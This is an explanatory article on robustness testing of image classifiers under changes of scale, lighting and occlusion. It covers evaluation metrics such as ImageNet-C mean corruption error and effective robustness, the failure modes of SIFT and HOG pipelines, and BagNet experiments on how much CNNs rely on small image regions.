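# Robustness testing of image classifiers under changes in scale, lighting and occlusion

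## What a robustness test measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 50". Developers usually report its accuracy, the share of test photographs it labels correctly, on photographs much like the ones it learned from. Robustness testing measures how much of that accuracy remains when the photographs change in ways that don't affect the correct label. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the studies it reviewed, accuracy often fell by as much as 30 to 40% between clean and naturally degraded images.

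Suppose someone photographs a stop sign from five metres away, from eighty metres away, at night with only headlights on it, and in summer, when a branch has grown across its lower half. The sign fills most of the first picture but is a small speck in the second. In the third its red is nearly brown, and in the fourth half the lettering is hidden. The four images have little in common pixel by pixel, but the correct label for each is "stop sign", and a robust classifier has to return it every time. A fair test contains only pictures that people can still label, so it would exclude one taken from so far away that the sign covers two or three pixels and nobody could name it.

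Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks that learn from example images both what to measure in an image and how to classify it from those measurements. Many robustness tests start from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image. A filter in the first layer might respond to an edge at a certain angle. Each later layer applies its own filters to the output of the layer before it, and so draws on a larger region of the image. The CNNs AlexNet (2012) and ResNet-50 (2015) are reference points in the tests below.

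A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. It can combine information from the top and bottom edges of the stop sign in its first layer, whereas a CNN usually needs several layers to do so.

CLIP-type models can use either a CNN or a ViT to process images, but they are trained to match images with captions, usually taken from the web. To classify an image, the model compares it with a short text for each label ("a photo of a stop sign") and returns the label whose text matches best.

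### Nuisance factors, invariance and distribution shift

A nuisance factor is a property of the scene or camera that changes the image but not the correct label. Whether a property is a nuisance depends on the task. The size of the sign in the picture is a nuisance for naming the sign but the main clue for estimating its distance. Drenkow and colleagues sort these factors by the stage at which they affect the image. Weather, lighting and objects that block the view belong to the environment, the camera's position, lens and noise belong to the sensor, and file compression and similar processing come last. Under this scheme, the eighty-metre photograph differs from the first one at the sensor stage, while the night and the branch are environmental changes.

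A classifier is invariant to a nuisance factor if its output stays the same when that factor changes, but the output can still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly invariant to scale, lighting and occlusion, so most tests measure accuracy rather than consistency alone.

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training images and the images it has to label in use. Drenkow and colleagues define it more narrowly. If a system that reads street signs is trained only on photographs from one country, they count moving it to a country with different sign designs and another language as a shift. In their view, snow in the home country is not a shift, because it is a rare part of the same distribution and a developer who waited there would eventually see it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in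 Image Classification*, use the wider sense, which includes simulated snow. They call a shift natural if the test uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has modified existing images to make it.

### Five ways of making the test images

The easiest way to make test images is to use a script to darken, blur, shrink or partly cover existing photographs. The tester can compare each altered image with its original, so any change in the classifier's label must come from the alteration. The tester can also apply exactly the same setting to any number of images. However, the altered images may not resemble what a camera would record. For example, darkening a daytime photograph does not add headlight glare, and it leaves the shadows cast by the sun in place.

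The numbered levels of an alteration are also an unreliable guide to its strength. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compared two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 and found that the levels did not match. They then compared the images at each level with the originals, using three standard measures of image difference, and found uneven steps between levels even within one benchmark. Level 3 blur and level 3 fog are therefore not equally strong. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) calls the choice of levels in such benchmarks arbitrary.

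With 3D rendering, the tester builds the scene in software from a model of the sign, a virtual camera, lamps and, if wanted, a branch. The tester can move the camera from five metres to eighty without changing anything else, measure accuracy at fifty points along the way, and plot it against distance. However, rendered surfaces and backgrounds can look slightly wrong, and a classifier trained on photographs may fail on them for that reason alone. Such a test therefore needs a control set of rendered views, at an ordinary distance and in ordinary light, on which the classifier scores about as well as it does on photographs.

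In generative editing, the tester gives an image generator a photograph of the sign and an instruction such as "the same scene at night". The result may include street lamps and reflections on wet asphalt that would take a long time to model by hand. But the tester cannot control the changes exactly. The generator cannot be relied on to reduce the light to a third, and it may redraw the lettering while darkening the sky. People then have to check the results and discard images whose labels are no longer correct.

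In controlled photography, the photographer takes pictures of the real sign, setting the distance with a tape measure or the light with a lamp. The optics, sensor noise and shadows are all real. The work is slow, so tests tend to include few objects, and outdoor conditions can change between shots, as when the sun goes behind a cloud. ObjectNet, for which people photographed objects in a variety of scenes, shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

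The remaining option is to search existing photographs for signs that are small, dark or half hidden. The scenes are real and varied, but one factor rarely changes alone. Distant signs may be beside fast roads more often than on city streets, and night photographs tend to be noisier and blurrier than daytime ones, so a low score on the night photographs may not be due to darkness.

A test set's difficulty also depends on how its images were selected. Much of the difficulty of ImageNet-A came from using a ResNet-50 to select its images. The compilers downloaded labelled photographs from Flickr and other sites and kept the ones that this model misclassified. When Taori and colleagues tested other classifiers on the set, those less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5% with 200 classes). Among the most accurate classifiers, each additional percentage point of accuracy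 on ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

### Turning accuracies into a score

Write A₀ for a classifier's accuracy on the unchanged images and A₁ for its accuracy on the changed ones. The two simplest measures are:

accuracy gap = A₁ − A₀

retained accuracy = A₁ / A₀

A classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% has an accuracy gap of −18 percentage points and a retained accuracy of 0.8, a ratio that Drenkow and colleagues list as the "robustness score". Neither number means much unless the two sets of images have the same classes and correct labels. When Taori and colleagues tested models on ObjectNet, they recomputed the ImageNet accuracies on only the shared classes, so that a difference in classes would not be mistaken for a loss of robustness.

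Both measures are averages over the changed images, and an average can hide a condition in which the classifier fails badly. Worst-case accuracy over a range guards against that. The tester picks a set of settings s, say a series of distances from 5 to 80 metres, and computes one of two things:

worst-setting accuracy = the lowest A(s) among the settings tested

per-image worst-case accuracy = the share of objects labelled correctly at every setting tested

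The per-image figure can never be higher than worst-setting accuracy, and it can be far lower. Suppose a classifier scores 90% at each of four distances but mislabels different signs each time. Its worst-setting accuracy is 90%, but it labels only 60% of the signs correctly at all four distances. Taori and colleagues applied the per-image measure to video, scoring each classifier on the worst frame in a neighbourhood of 20 nearly identical ones. A similar measure to worst-setting accuracy uses subgroups of the data in place of settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes the lowest accuracy in any pre-defined subgroup as its main measure and also reports the average. All these worst-case figures depend on what the tester thought to try, since adding settings can lower them but never raise them. Adversarial search goes further by using an algorithm to look for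 the worst change within a fixed budget.

Effective robustness deals with a different difficulty. Classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary images also tend to be more accurate on changed ones, so a new training method can appear to add robustness when it has only added accuracy. Taori and colleagues took 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet with no special provision for robustness, plotted accuracy on changed images against accuracy on ordinary ones, and fitted a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

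ρ = A₁ − β(A₀)

where β(A₀) is the accuracy on changed images that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy A₀. The line is straight only after a change of scale, the logit:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b

with a and b fitted to the standard models. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so that going from 98% to 99% counts as a much bigger step than going from 50% to 51%.

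ImageNetV2 is a set of new photographs collected to reproduce the ImageNet test set. In a 2020 comparison, a line fitted to models' accuracy on the two sets predicted their ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly, with an r² that rounds to 1.00. Even the model furthest above the line beat its predicted accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. In the same comparison, effective robustness to digital corruptions had a correlation of just 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

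Models trained on substantially more data tend to lie above the line, as *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also notes, but it can be hard to establish why. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, Taori and colleagues measured a ρ of up to 29.1 points for models with extra training data, but warned that this data might have contained such renditions. The same is possible for any CLIP-type model trained on web images, so a high ρ may mean only that the model saw similar pictures in training.

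A high ρ does not make a model worth using. Taori and colleagues use it alongside relative robustness, which is the accuracy on changed images with a training method minus the accuracy without it. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations averaged a ρ of 6.7 points on one of the video tests, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst-case frames than a plain ResNet-50.

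### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The last measure, mean corruption error, comes from a particular benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of digital corruption to the ImageNet validation images and called the result ImageNet-C. The types fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
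- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types of damage comes at five levels of severity, from barely visible to near destruction, which makes 75 versions of the image set. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the damage within a level, so that each image gets a different fog cloud, for example. They asked researchers not to train on the 15 types, since a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supplied four extra types for tuning.

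Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average over all 75 versions would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided by the errors of AlexNet. For one corruption type, let E₁ to E₅ be the classifier's error rates at the five severities and R₁ to R₅ those of AlexNet. Then:

corruption error (CE) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅)

mean corruption error (mCE) = the average of the 15 CE values, in percent

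Corruption error (CE) expresses a classifier's error as a percentage of AlexNet's, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. AlexNet's average error was 56.5% on the brightness images and 92.3% under impulse noise, so removing one percentage point of error lowers the CE by about 1.8 for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for the ImageNet-C task, so published scores need to be compared with care.

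An mCE can improve simply because a classifier makes fewer errors on everything. To isolate the decline, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative version that first subtracts the error on clean images, E₀ or R₀:

relative CE = ((E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)) / ((R₁ − R₀) + … + (R₅ − R₀))

The two versions can rank real networks differently. VGG-19, a deeper CNN from 2014, scores better than AlexNet on mCE (88.9 to 100) but worse on relative mCE (122.9 to 100). Under JPEG compression, for example, AlexNet's error rises about 17 points, from 43.5% on clean images to 60.7%. VGG-19's error rises about 29 points, from 27.6% to about 57%, so it still makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet despite the larger increase.

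ImageNet-C tests neither object size nor occlusion. Pixelation lowers the resolution, but the stop sign still fills the same part of the frame. Zoom blur imitates the smearing caused by a camera moving quickly forward. Snow and frost cover patches of the image regardless of where the object is, and spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens, is only among the four extra types. A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, includes gradual changes of scale and checks whether the label changes between successive frames. The noise, brightness and contrast types are somewhat relevant to the sign at night, but a good mCE is not evidence that a classifier will recognise the sign at eighty metres or behind the branch.

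### Two classifiers that change places

An invented example shows how much the result of a robustness test depends on the choice of measure. Classifier P correctly labels 95% of ordinary sign photographs, 86% of distant ones, 92% of those taken at night and 62% of those with a branch in the way. The figures for classifier Q, in the same order, are 80%, 68%, 66% and 64%. Suppose that a line fitted to other sign classifiers predicts accuracy on the changed photographs from accuracy on ordinary ones, and that it predicts 82% for P and 58% for Q. Suppose also that a reference model has error rates of 40% on distant photographs, 40% on night photographs and 50% on those with a branch in the way.

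| Measure | P | Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on changed photographs | 80% | 66% | P |
| Accuracy gap | −15 points | −14 points | Q |
| Retained accuracy | 0.842 | 0.825 | P |
| Worst-setting accuracy | 62% | 64% | Q |
| Effective robustness | −2 points | +8 points | Q |
| Mean error relative to the reference model (lower is better) | 44 | 79 | P |

For a car, P is the better choice. It is 18 points more accurate than Q on distant signs and 26 points more accurate at night. It is 2 points less accurate on signs behind branches, a difference of four photographs, since each condition has 200. Q has the smaller gap partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with. The +8 would still matter to a researcher deciding whether to try Q's training method on a stronger network.

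The averages in the table give the three conditions equal weight. Drenkow and colleagues criticise the standard measures for doing the same, since real conditions differ widely in how often they occur and in how serious a mistake would be. On a route where branches hid nine in ten signs, and the rest were evenly split between distant signs and signs in darkness, P would average 64.7% and Q 64.3%.

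## Hand-engineered recognition pipelines and where they failed

Until neural networks displaced them in the 2010s, most recognition systems were hand-engineered pipelines. People designed the image measurements, and only the final decision rule came from training data. That rule was often a support vector machine (SVM). The simplest kind multiplies each measurement by a learned weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. Designers chose each step to cancel a particular change in the image, so we can predict from the design where a step should fail and compare the prediction with test results.

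Most of the measurements start from the gradient, the direction in which brightness rises fastest at a pixel and how steeply it rises. The borders of the white letters on a stop sign have strong gradients, and the plain red between them has almost no gradient.

### SIFT, step by step

David Lowe introduced the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) in 1999. SIFT finds distinctive spots in an image, describes each with 128 numbers and matches the spots to those in stored images of known objects.

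1. **Scale-space extrema.** The program blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts neighbouring versions from each other. A blob gives the strongest response at the blur level that suits its size. A pixel becomes a candidate if its value is higher or lower than those of all 26 neighbours: eight around it, and nine each at the next finer and next coarser level. The program drops candidates with low contrast, and those on a straight edge, because their position along the edge is uncertain. The blur level then sets the size of the patch to cut out, which is how Lowe built in invariance to scale.

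2. **Orientation.** The program makes a histogram of the gradient directions in the patch, giving strong gradients more weight, and turns the patch so that the most common direction always points the same way. This cancels rotation in the image plane, as when the camera is tilted.

3. **Gradient histogram.** The program divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid and adds up the gradient strengths in eight directions within each cell, which gives the 128 numbers. An edge can move a little within its cell without changing them much, so the descriptor tolerates small distortions and small errors in placing the patch.

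4. **Normalisation.** The program divides the 128 numbers by the square root of the sum of their squares. This cancels changes in contrast.

5. **Matching.** For each descriptor, the program finds the nearest stored one. It rejects the match if the distance is more than 0.8 times the distance to the nearest descriptor from a different object. Lowe found that this rule removed 90% of the false matches and less than 5% of the correct ones. The program then looks for groups of at least three matches that agree on the object's position, size and orientation. With a branch across the lower half of the sign, matches from the upper half can be enough.

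The first step works well when the object is large enough. *A Comparison of Affine Region Detectors* (Mikolajczyk, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2006) illustrates it with a closely related filter and two photographs taken at different zoom settings. The filter selected sizes of 10.1 and 3.9 for the same spot, a ratio of 2.6, which is close to the true zoom factor of 2.5.

### HOG and the bag of visual words

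SIFT matching can find a particular object again, but it is less suited to a category such as "car", whose members look different from one another. Two other designs fed gradient measurements to a trained classifier.

Dalal and Triggs introduced histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) in 2005 to detect people. HOG divides a fixed-size window into small cells, typically 8 × 8 pixels, and makes a gradient histogram for each. It normalises the histograms over small groups of neighbouring cells and passes them to an SVM. The result therefore changes little if an arm moves slightly within a cell or half of the body is in shade. HOG has no step for selecting a scale or an orientation. To find people of different sizes, the detector scans enlarged and reduced copies of the image with the same window. Each cell has a fixed position in the window, so if a parked car hides a person's legs, the lower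 cells contain gradients from the car instead of the legs.

To build a bag-of-visual-words classifier, the designer collects local descriptors, often SIFT, from many training images and clusters them into a few hundred groups. The centre of each group is a "visual word". For a new image, the program assigns each descriptor to its nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. An SVM then classifies the image from the counts alone. The counts ignore position, so the object can be anywhere in the frame. Covering part of the object removes only some of the words. But an image of a stop sign cut up and shuffled would have nearly the same counts as the intact sign. BagNet, a neural network described in the next section, classifies images in a similar way. Later versions of the bag of visual words counted the words separately in different parts of the image, which restored some of the layout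 but gave up some of the invariance to position.

### A dimmer lamp and a moved lamp

Suppose that a change of exposure turns every brightness value I into aI + b, where a is greater than zero. Gradients come from differences between nearby pixels, so b cancels out:

(aI₁ + b) − (aI₂ + b) = a(I₁ − I₂)

Every gradient keeps its direction and becomes a times as strong. Each entry in the SIFT histogram h is a sum of gradient strengths, so h becomes ah. Dividing by the length ‖h‖, the square root of the sum of squares, removes a as well:

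ah / ‖ah‖ = ah / (a‖h‖) = h / ‖h‖

For example, three neighbouring pixels with values 40, 60 and 100 have differences of 20 and 40. If a lighting change multiplies each value by a = 0.5 and adds b = 10, the values become 30, 40 and 60, and the differences become 10 and 20. Scaling each pair of differences to unit length gives 0.45 and 0.89 in both cases. This holds only while the values stay within the range the camera can record. If a long exposure pushes both the letters and their surroundings to the maximum value, the edge between them disappears.

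Mikolajczyk and Schmid (2005) checked this in *A Performance Evaluation of Local Descriptors*, using photographs taken with different camera settings. Some descriptors were plain derivatives of brightness. Without normalisation these matched worse but did not fail completely, because taking a derivative already removes the constant brightness offset b.

Light from a new direction is a different matter. The brightness of a matte surface depends on the angle at which light hits it, and moving the lamp changes that angle by different amounts at different points. In place of a single a there is now a factor a(x) that varies across the image. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the product rule gives:

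I′(x) = a(x) I(x)

∇I′ = a∇I + I∇a

The second term comes from the lighting and the object's shape, and dividing by a single number cannot remove it. On a flat matte sign, *a* is nearly the same everywhere, so the term is close to zero and the descriptor barely changes. On a grey box, the descriptor can change a lot when the lamp moves. With the lamp on the left, the left face might have a brightness of 100 and the right face 40. With the lamp on the right, these values are swapped. The edge between the faces stays in the same place, but its gradient points the opposite way, so SIFT counts it in a different bin. With the lamp in front, both faces may have a brightness of 70, and the edge disappears.

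Cast shadows add edges to an image. If the shadow of a post falls across half of a plain panel, that half might drop from 100 to 30 while the other half stays at 100. No single choice of a and b can turn 100 into both values. Lowe limited the damage by capping each of the 128 normalised numbers at 0.2 and normalising again, so that a few very strong edges could not dominate. The cap reduces the weight of a shadow edge but does not remove it, and it cannot correct a reversed edge.

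### How often detectors found the same spot again

The best-known tests of local features mostly applied changes that the features were designed to handle. Mikolajczyk, Tuytelaars and colleagues compared six region detectors, which find patches in an image as SIFT's first step does, but also stretch each patch to fit a surface seen at an angle. The test set had eight series of six images. Each scene was flat or the camera stayed in one place, so a single formula could map every point in one image to its position in another.

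To score a pair of images, the testers mapped the regions from the second image back onto the first. A region counted as found again if the overlap of the two versions was at least 60% of the area they covered together. The testers first rescaled the regions to a standard size, since large regions overlap more easily. Then:

repeatability = regions found again / the smaller of the two region counts

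Only regions in the part of the scene visible in both images entered the calculation.

| Change | How the testers made it | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Moved the camera by up to about 60° | 40–78% at 20°, falling to 10–46% at large angles |
| Scale | Zoomed by a factor of up to about four | For an edge-based detector, 60% falling to 28% on a scene with clear outlines and under 20% on a textured one |
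| Blur | Changed the focus | Nearly constant for all but one detector |
| Compression | Saved JPEG files at 40% down to 2% quality | 95% at best |
| Light | Changed the camera's aperture | Nearly constant |

Repeatability percentages do not show the fall in the number of usable regions. The Hessian-Affine detector, which looks for blobs, found about 1,300 corresponding regions on a graffiti-covered wall, but fewer than 200 at a large viewing angle. The number also drops when the camera zooms out, because the small regions become too small to detect. A detector can therefore have respectable repeatability on a distant stop sign and still find too few regions for the sign to be identified.

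The lighting test covered only changes in aperture, which make the whole image lighter or darker and are close to the aI + b case. The lamps did not move, so the result does not extend to changes in shadows.

Rey-Otero, Delbracio and Morel (2014), in *Comparing Feature Detectors*, argue that the score favours detectors that find the same structure several times in overlapping regions. Mikolajczyk and colleagues had noted a related problem: in an image crowded with regions, some will match by accident. They therefore reported absolute numbers alongside the score and, for one pair of images, checked that the ranking stayed the same as the number of regions varied.

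A region detected in both images is useful only if its descriptors also match. Mikolajczyk and Schmid compared ten descriptors on similar images. GLOH, their own extension of SIFT, performed best in most tests, closely followed by SIFT. In an example with a viewpoint change of more than 50°, 747 regions corresponded between the two images. Of GLOH's 400 closest matches, 192 were correct, compared with 44 for the weakest descriptor. All the descriptors performed worse under focus blur, even though nothing in the scene had moved, and Mikolajczyk and Schmid warned that tests on artificially altered images often overestimate how well descriptors handle such changes.

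Solid objects were harder than flat scenes. Moreels and Perona (2005), in *Evaluation of Features Detectors and Descriptors Based on 3D Objects*, photographed 100 objects from 144 viewpoints under three lighting conditions. No combination of detector and descriptor performed well once the viewpoint changed by more than 25 to 30°. The best combination for changes in viewpoint and lighting used SIFT, while another descriptor, shape context, did best for changes in scale.

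### A simple filter model and Caltech-101

Matching tests do not show whether a whole pipeline can recognise a category. To test that, researchers in the 2000s relied heavily on Caltech-101, a set of 9,144 photographs in 101 object categories plus a "background" category. Guessing would give less than 1% accuracy, and by 2006 several systems had passed 60%. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, doubted that these scores meant much, so they tested a model so simple that it should have scored badly.

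The model imitates V1, the first stage of visual processing in the primate brain. It converts the image to grey, evens out local contrast and applies 96 filters, each of which responds to stripes of one of six widths and one of 16 orientations. It clips the filter outputs to between 0 and 1, normalises them again and shrinks each of the 96 output images to 30 × 30. A standard step then reduces the number of measurements, and a linear SVM classifies the image. The model does not select a scale, find the object or correct for its pose.

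On Caltech-101, the model scored 61% with 15 training images per category and 67% with 30. It matched or beat five leading systems from 2006, although a hybrid method from 2007 had scored higher. A linear SVM on raw grey pixels scored 16.1% and 17.3%, so the filters clearly helped. On Caltech-256, a larger successor with 257 categories, the model scored 24% with 15 training images per category, which was competitive with the first published results.

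Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo then built a test with two categories instead of 102, which would normally make it easier. They rendered 3D models of cars and planes and placed them on backgrounds of noise, scrambled scenes or intact scenes. At the lowest level of variation, all the objects had the same position, size and pose. At each higher level, they drew these properties at random from a wider range. On their scale, 100% variation in size meant a doubling, and 100% variation in position meant a shift by the full extent of the object.

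Accuracy fell quickly as the variation increased, eventually reaching 50%, no better than guessing. A shortage of training data did not cause the decline, since increasing the training images per category from 100 to 1,530 improved accuracy by only 2.7% at the fourth level of variation. The decline was slightly steeper in a version with up to four categories.

Pinto and colleagues concluded that Caltech-101 was an inadequate test. They pointed out that its backgrounds correlate with the categories and that, in most of its photographs, the photographer framed the object deliberately. A model that cannot handle shifted objects loses little accuracy if the objects are rarely shifted. The experiment does not establish how much of the 67% came from backgrounds and how much from regular framing. It also did not include changes in lighting or occlusion, which Pinto and colleagues list among the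 variations still to be tested.

### Five published pipelines under the same kind of test

The 2008 study left the leading systems an obvious defence. The V1-like model had no machinery for coping with variation, whereas they did, so its failure said little about them. A follow-up tested this directly. Pinto, Barhomi and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing State-of-the-Art Visual Features on Invariant Object Recognition Tasks*, put five published sets of features through controlled variation, along with the V1-like model and raw pixels:

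- SIFT descriptors on a regular grid of points
- PHOW, a bag of 300 visual words with separate counts for different parts of the image
- PHOG, which combines HOG-style gradient histograms in the same way
- Geometric Blur, which describes the surroundings of edge points and blurs more with distance from the point
- Sparse Localized Features (SLF), a model inspired by the visual cortex that keeps the strongest response over a range of nearby positions and sizes

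The researchers first confirmed that each pipeline matched or slightly exceeded its published accuracy on Caltech-101, so a faulty implementation could not explain a poor result on the new test.

The new test again began with rendered cars and planes, now on backgrounds drawn from more than 2,000 photographs of natural scenes. No background appeared twice in a training or test set, so classifiers could not use it to identify the category. All the images were grey. Each category had 150 training and 150 test images. Position, size and rotation varied together over seven levels, with rotations of up to 90° at the highest.

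Most of the five performed at or below the level of the V1-like model, and some did worse than raw pixels. Only SLF was consistently better than both baselines. The ranking hardly changed with newly drawn images, three times as much training data, animals and boats in place of cars and planes, or all four categories at once (the average rank correlation between these tests was 0.95). It was also similar when the testers removed one type of variation at a time, with an average correlation of 0.90, though the lowest was 0.64.

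To compare types of variation, the testers chose an amount of each that lowered the raw-pixel classifier's accuracy by 10 points. Most of the features then performed best under changes of position and worse under rotation in depth, which brings new sides of the object into view. SLF followed this pattern too, as expected of a model designed for changes of position and size.

Backgrounds had a large effect on performance. Geometric Blur and PHOW both did very well on plain black backgrounds, but their performance dropped more than the others' on natural scenes. PHOW had been reasonably good at telling cars from planes, but in a separate test on telling faces apart, it was no better than raw pixels.

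The study used only five 3D models per category, and objects pasted onto unrelated scenes look odd, though people find the images trivially easy, according to the paper. Like its predecessor, the study did not test changes in lighting or occlusion.

### Pedestrians by height and occlusion

Evidence on small and partly hidden objects comes from a different task, pedestrian detection. A detector has to find every person in an image and draw a box around each, so its main measure is the share of people it misses at a given number of false alarms. The Caltech pedestrian benchmark, which shares no images with Caltech-101, is video filmed from a car in ordinary traffic. In 2012 Dollár and colleagues published an evaluation of 16 detectors, nearly all of which used gradient histograms in some form.

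One evaluation of pedestrian detectors grouped people by their height in the image: at least 80 pixels, 30 to 80 pixels, and less than 30. The detectors worked best on the tallest group and much less well on the middle one, which matters for driving because those people are still far enough away for a car to brake. Performance also dropped sharply when up to about a third of a person's body was hidden. Detectors that model the body as separate parts might be expected to cope by using the parts still visible, but their performance dropped about as much as that of detectors that use a single template for the whole body.

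Size may not explain the whole difference between the height groups, since distant pedestrians also tend to be blurrier and to stand in front of more clutter.

### Which failures the designs predicted

The region detectors have trouble with solid objects because they assume that the surface inside a patch is roughly flat. Stretching the patch corrects for a slanted view only if this is true, as Mikolajczyk, Tuytelaars and colleagues state at the outset. Moving a lamp similarly breaks the assumption of a single a and b. The failure on small pedestrians was also foreseeable. A HOG window made for a person about 100 pixels tall fits one 30 pixels tall only if the program enlarges the image, which adds no detail. MSER was the one exception in the blur tests because it looks for areas with sharp boundaries, and blur softens them.

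The Caltech-101 pipelines did worse than expected on synthetic tests. After the 2008 study, six researchers, including designers of SIFT, Geometric Blur and SLF, published a reply. According to Pinto and colleagues, the six expected many of the leading features to deal "fairly well" with simpler synthetic tests. Of the five features that Pinto and colleagues then tested, only SLF clearly did.

The details of the pipelines explain much of this. The SIFT version in the 2011 test placed its descriptors on a fixed grid, 10 pixels apart, with patches of 32 × 32 pixels, so it left out the step that makes SIFT invariant to scale. The SVM also received the descriptors in grid order, so when a car moved across the image, its wheels changed a different set of measurements. Each descriptor still tolerated small shifts, but the classifier had no way to treat a car on the left and a car on the right as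 the same thing. Researchers had tested the individual features for invariance far more carefully than the classifiers built from them.

The bag of visual words kept much of its tolerance to position, but it counts every patch in the image, whether or not the patch belongs to the object. On a black background there is little besides the object to count, while in a street scene most of the words may come from buildings and trees. Results on Caltech-101 did not reveal this weakness, because the background was often a clue to the category and the extra words could even help.

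## Which local features learned classifiers rely on

Researchers can predict how SIFT or HOG will fail from the measurements their designers chose. A learned classifier instead has millions of weights set by training, and researchers have to find out by experiment which properties of an image those weights respond to.

A popular summary of these experiments is that neural networks recognise texture instead of shape. It merges three claims, and each can be true without the others:

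- The classifier uses small regions. Its score for "stop sign" comes from pieces of the image much smaller than the sign.
- The classifier uses texture, which means fine, repeating surface detail such as fur or brickwork.
- The classifier ignores arrangement. Its score stays the same if the pieces of the sign change places.

A network that recognizes a stop sign by a corner of the octagon and the letter S relies on small regions, but not on texture. If it also checks that the S is to the left of the T, it relies on arrangement too. Region size, texture and arrangement therefore need different tests. Restricting a network to small patches shows how well it can classify images from small regions alone, smoothing the surfaces in an image shows how much a network needs texture, and shuffling pieces of the image mainly tests its use of arrangement.

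### Small patches are enough for most of ImageNet

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that uses only small image regions. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which cannot combine neighbouring positions, so each output of the last convolutional layer is computed from a patch of 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels, depending on how many 3 × 3 filters remain. They called the network BagNet because it handles patches much as the bag of visual words handles descriptors.

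BagNet computes 2,048 measurements for each patch and uses learned weights to turn them into one score per class. It then averages the scores over all the patches:

score of class c = (1/N) · Σᵢ w_c · f(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the N patches, f(xᵢ) denotes its measurements, and w_c denotes the weights of class c. The predicted class is the one with the highest average. An average does not depend on the order of its terms, so the position of a patch does not affect the result. The contribution of each patch is also easy to see.

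In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared the three patch sizes with an unrestricted ResNet-50 using top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the five highest-scoring labels.

| Network | Patch as a share of a 224 × 224 image | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 × 9 | 0.2% | 70.0% |
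| BagNet, 17 × 17 | 0.6% | 80.3% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 | 2.2% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | no limit | 92.9% |

Brendel and Bethge themselves report slightly higher figures for the two larger sizes, 80.5% and 87.6%. With 17-pixel patches, BagNet matches AlexNet. The best hand-engineered bags of features had reached about 75%.

So most ImageNet photographs can be classified from small regions, without using their arrangement. BagNet's accuracy is not enough evidence that classifiers rely on texture rather than shape, because a 33-pixel patch can hold a complete small shape. When Brendel and Bethge examined the highest-scoring patches, they found beaks for flamingos and printed letters for book jackets. For the tench, a large fish, the patches often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often hold up the fish they catch in photographs.

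### How closely VGG-16 resembles a BagNet

Brendel and Bethge then looked for signs that ordinary networks work similarly. Most of their evidence concerns VGG-16, a CNN from 2014. Its class scores correlated at 0.70 with those of the 9-pixel BagNet and at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel version. They call this only a first hint, since two networks can reach similar scores in different ways.

A more direct test uses the fact that BagNet adds up evidence. If someone masks several patches that are far enough apart, the total loss of score must equal the sum of the losses from masking each patch alone:

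s(x) − s(x with all patches masked) = Σᵢ [s(x) − s(x with patch i masked)]

If a classifier adds up the evidence from each image part separately, a picture of five loose wheels carries more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle. If its output also depends on whether the wheels belong to a frame, the effect of masking several parts together will differ from the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid, replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, and measured how closely the combined effect matched the sum. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

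VGG-16 was also tested on scrambled images. A texture-synthesis algorithm made a new version of each photograph that kept the statistics of its local features but destroyed its layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. The algorithm does not work for ResNets, so there is no comparable figure for ResNet-50.

Together, these results are good evidence that VGG-16 relies mostly on small regions and loses little accuracy when their arrangement is disrupted. The evidence is weaker for the deeper networks of the same period, and the experiments did not include vision transformers.

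### A contour task that BagNet and ResNet-50 solve differently

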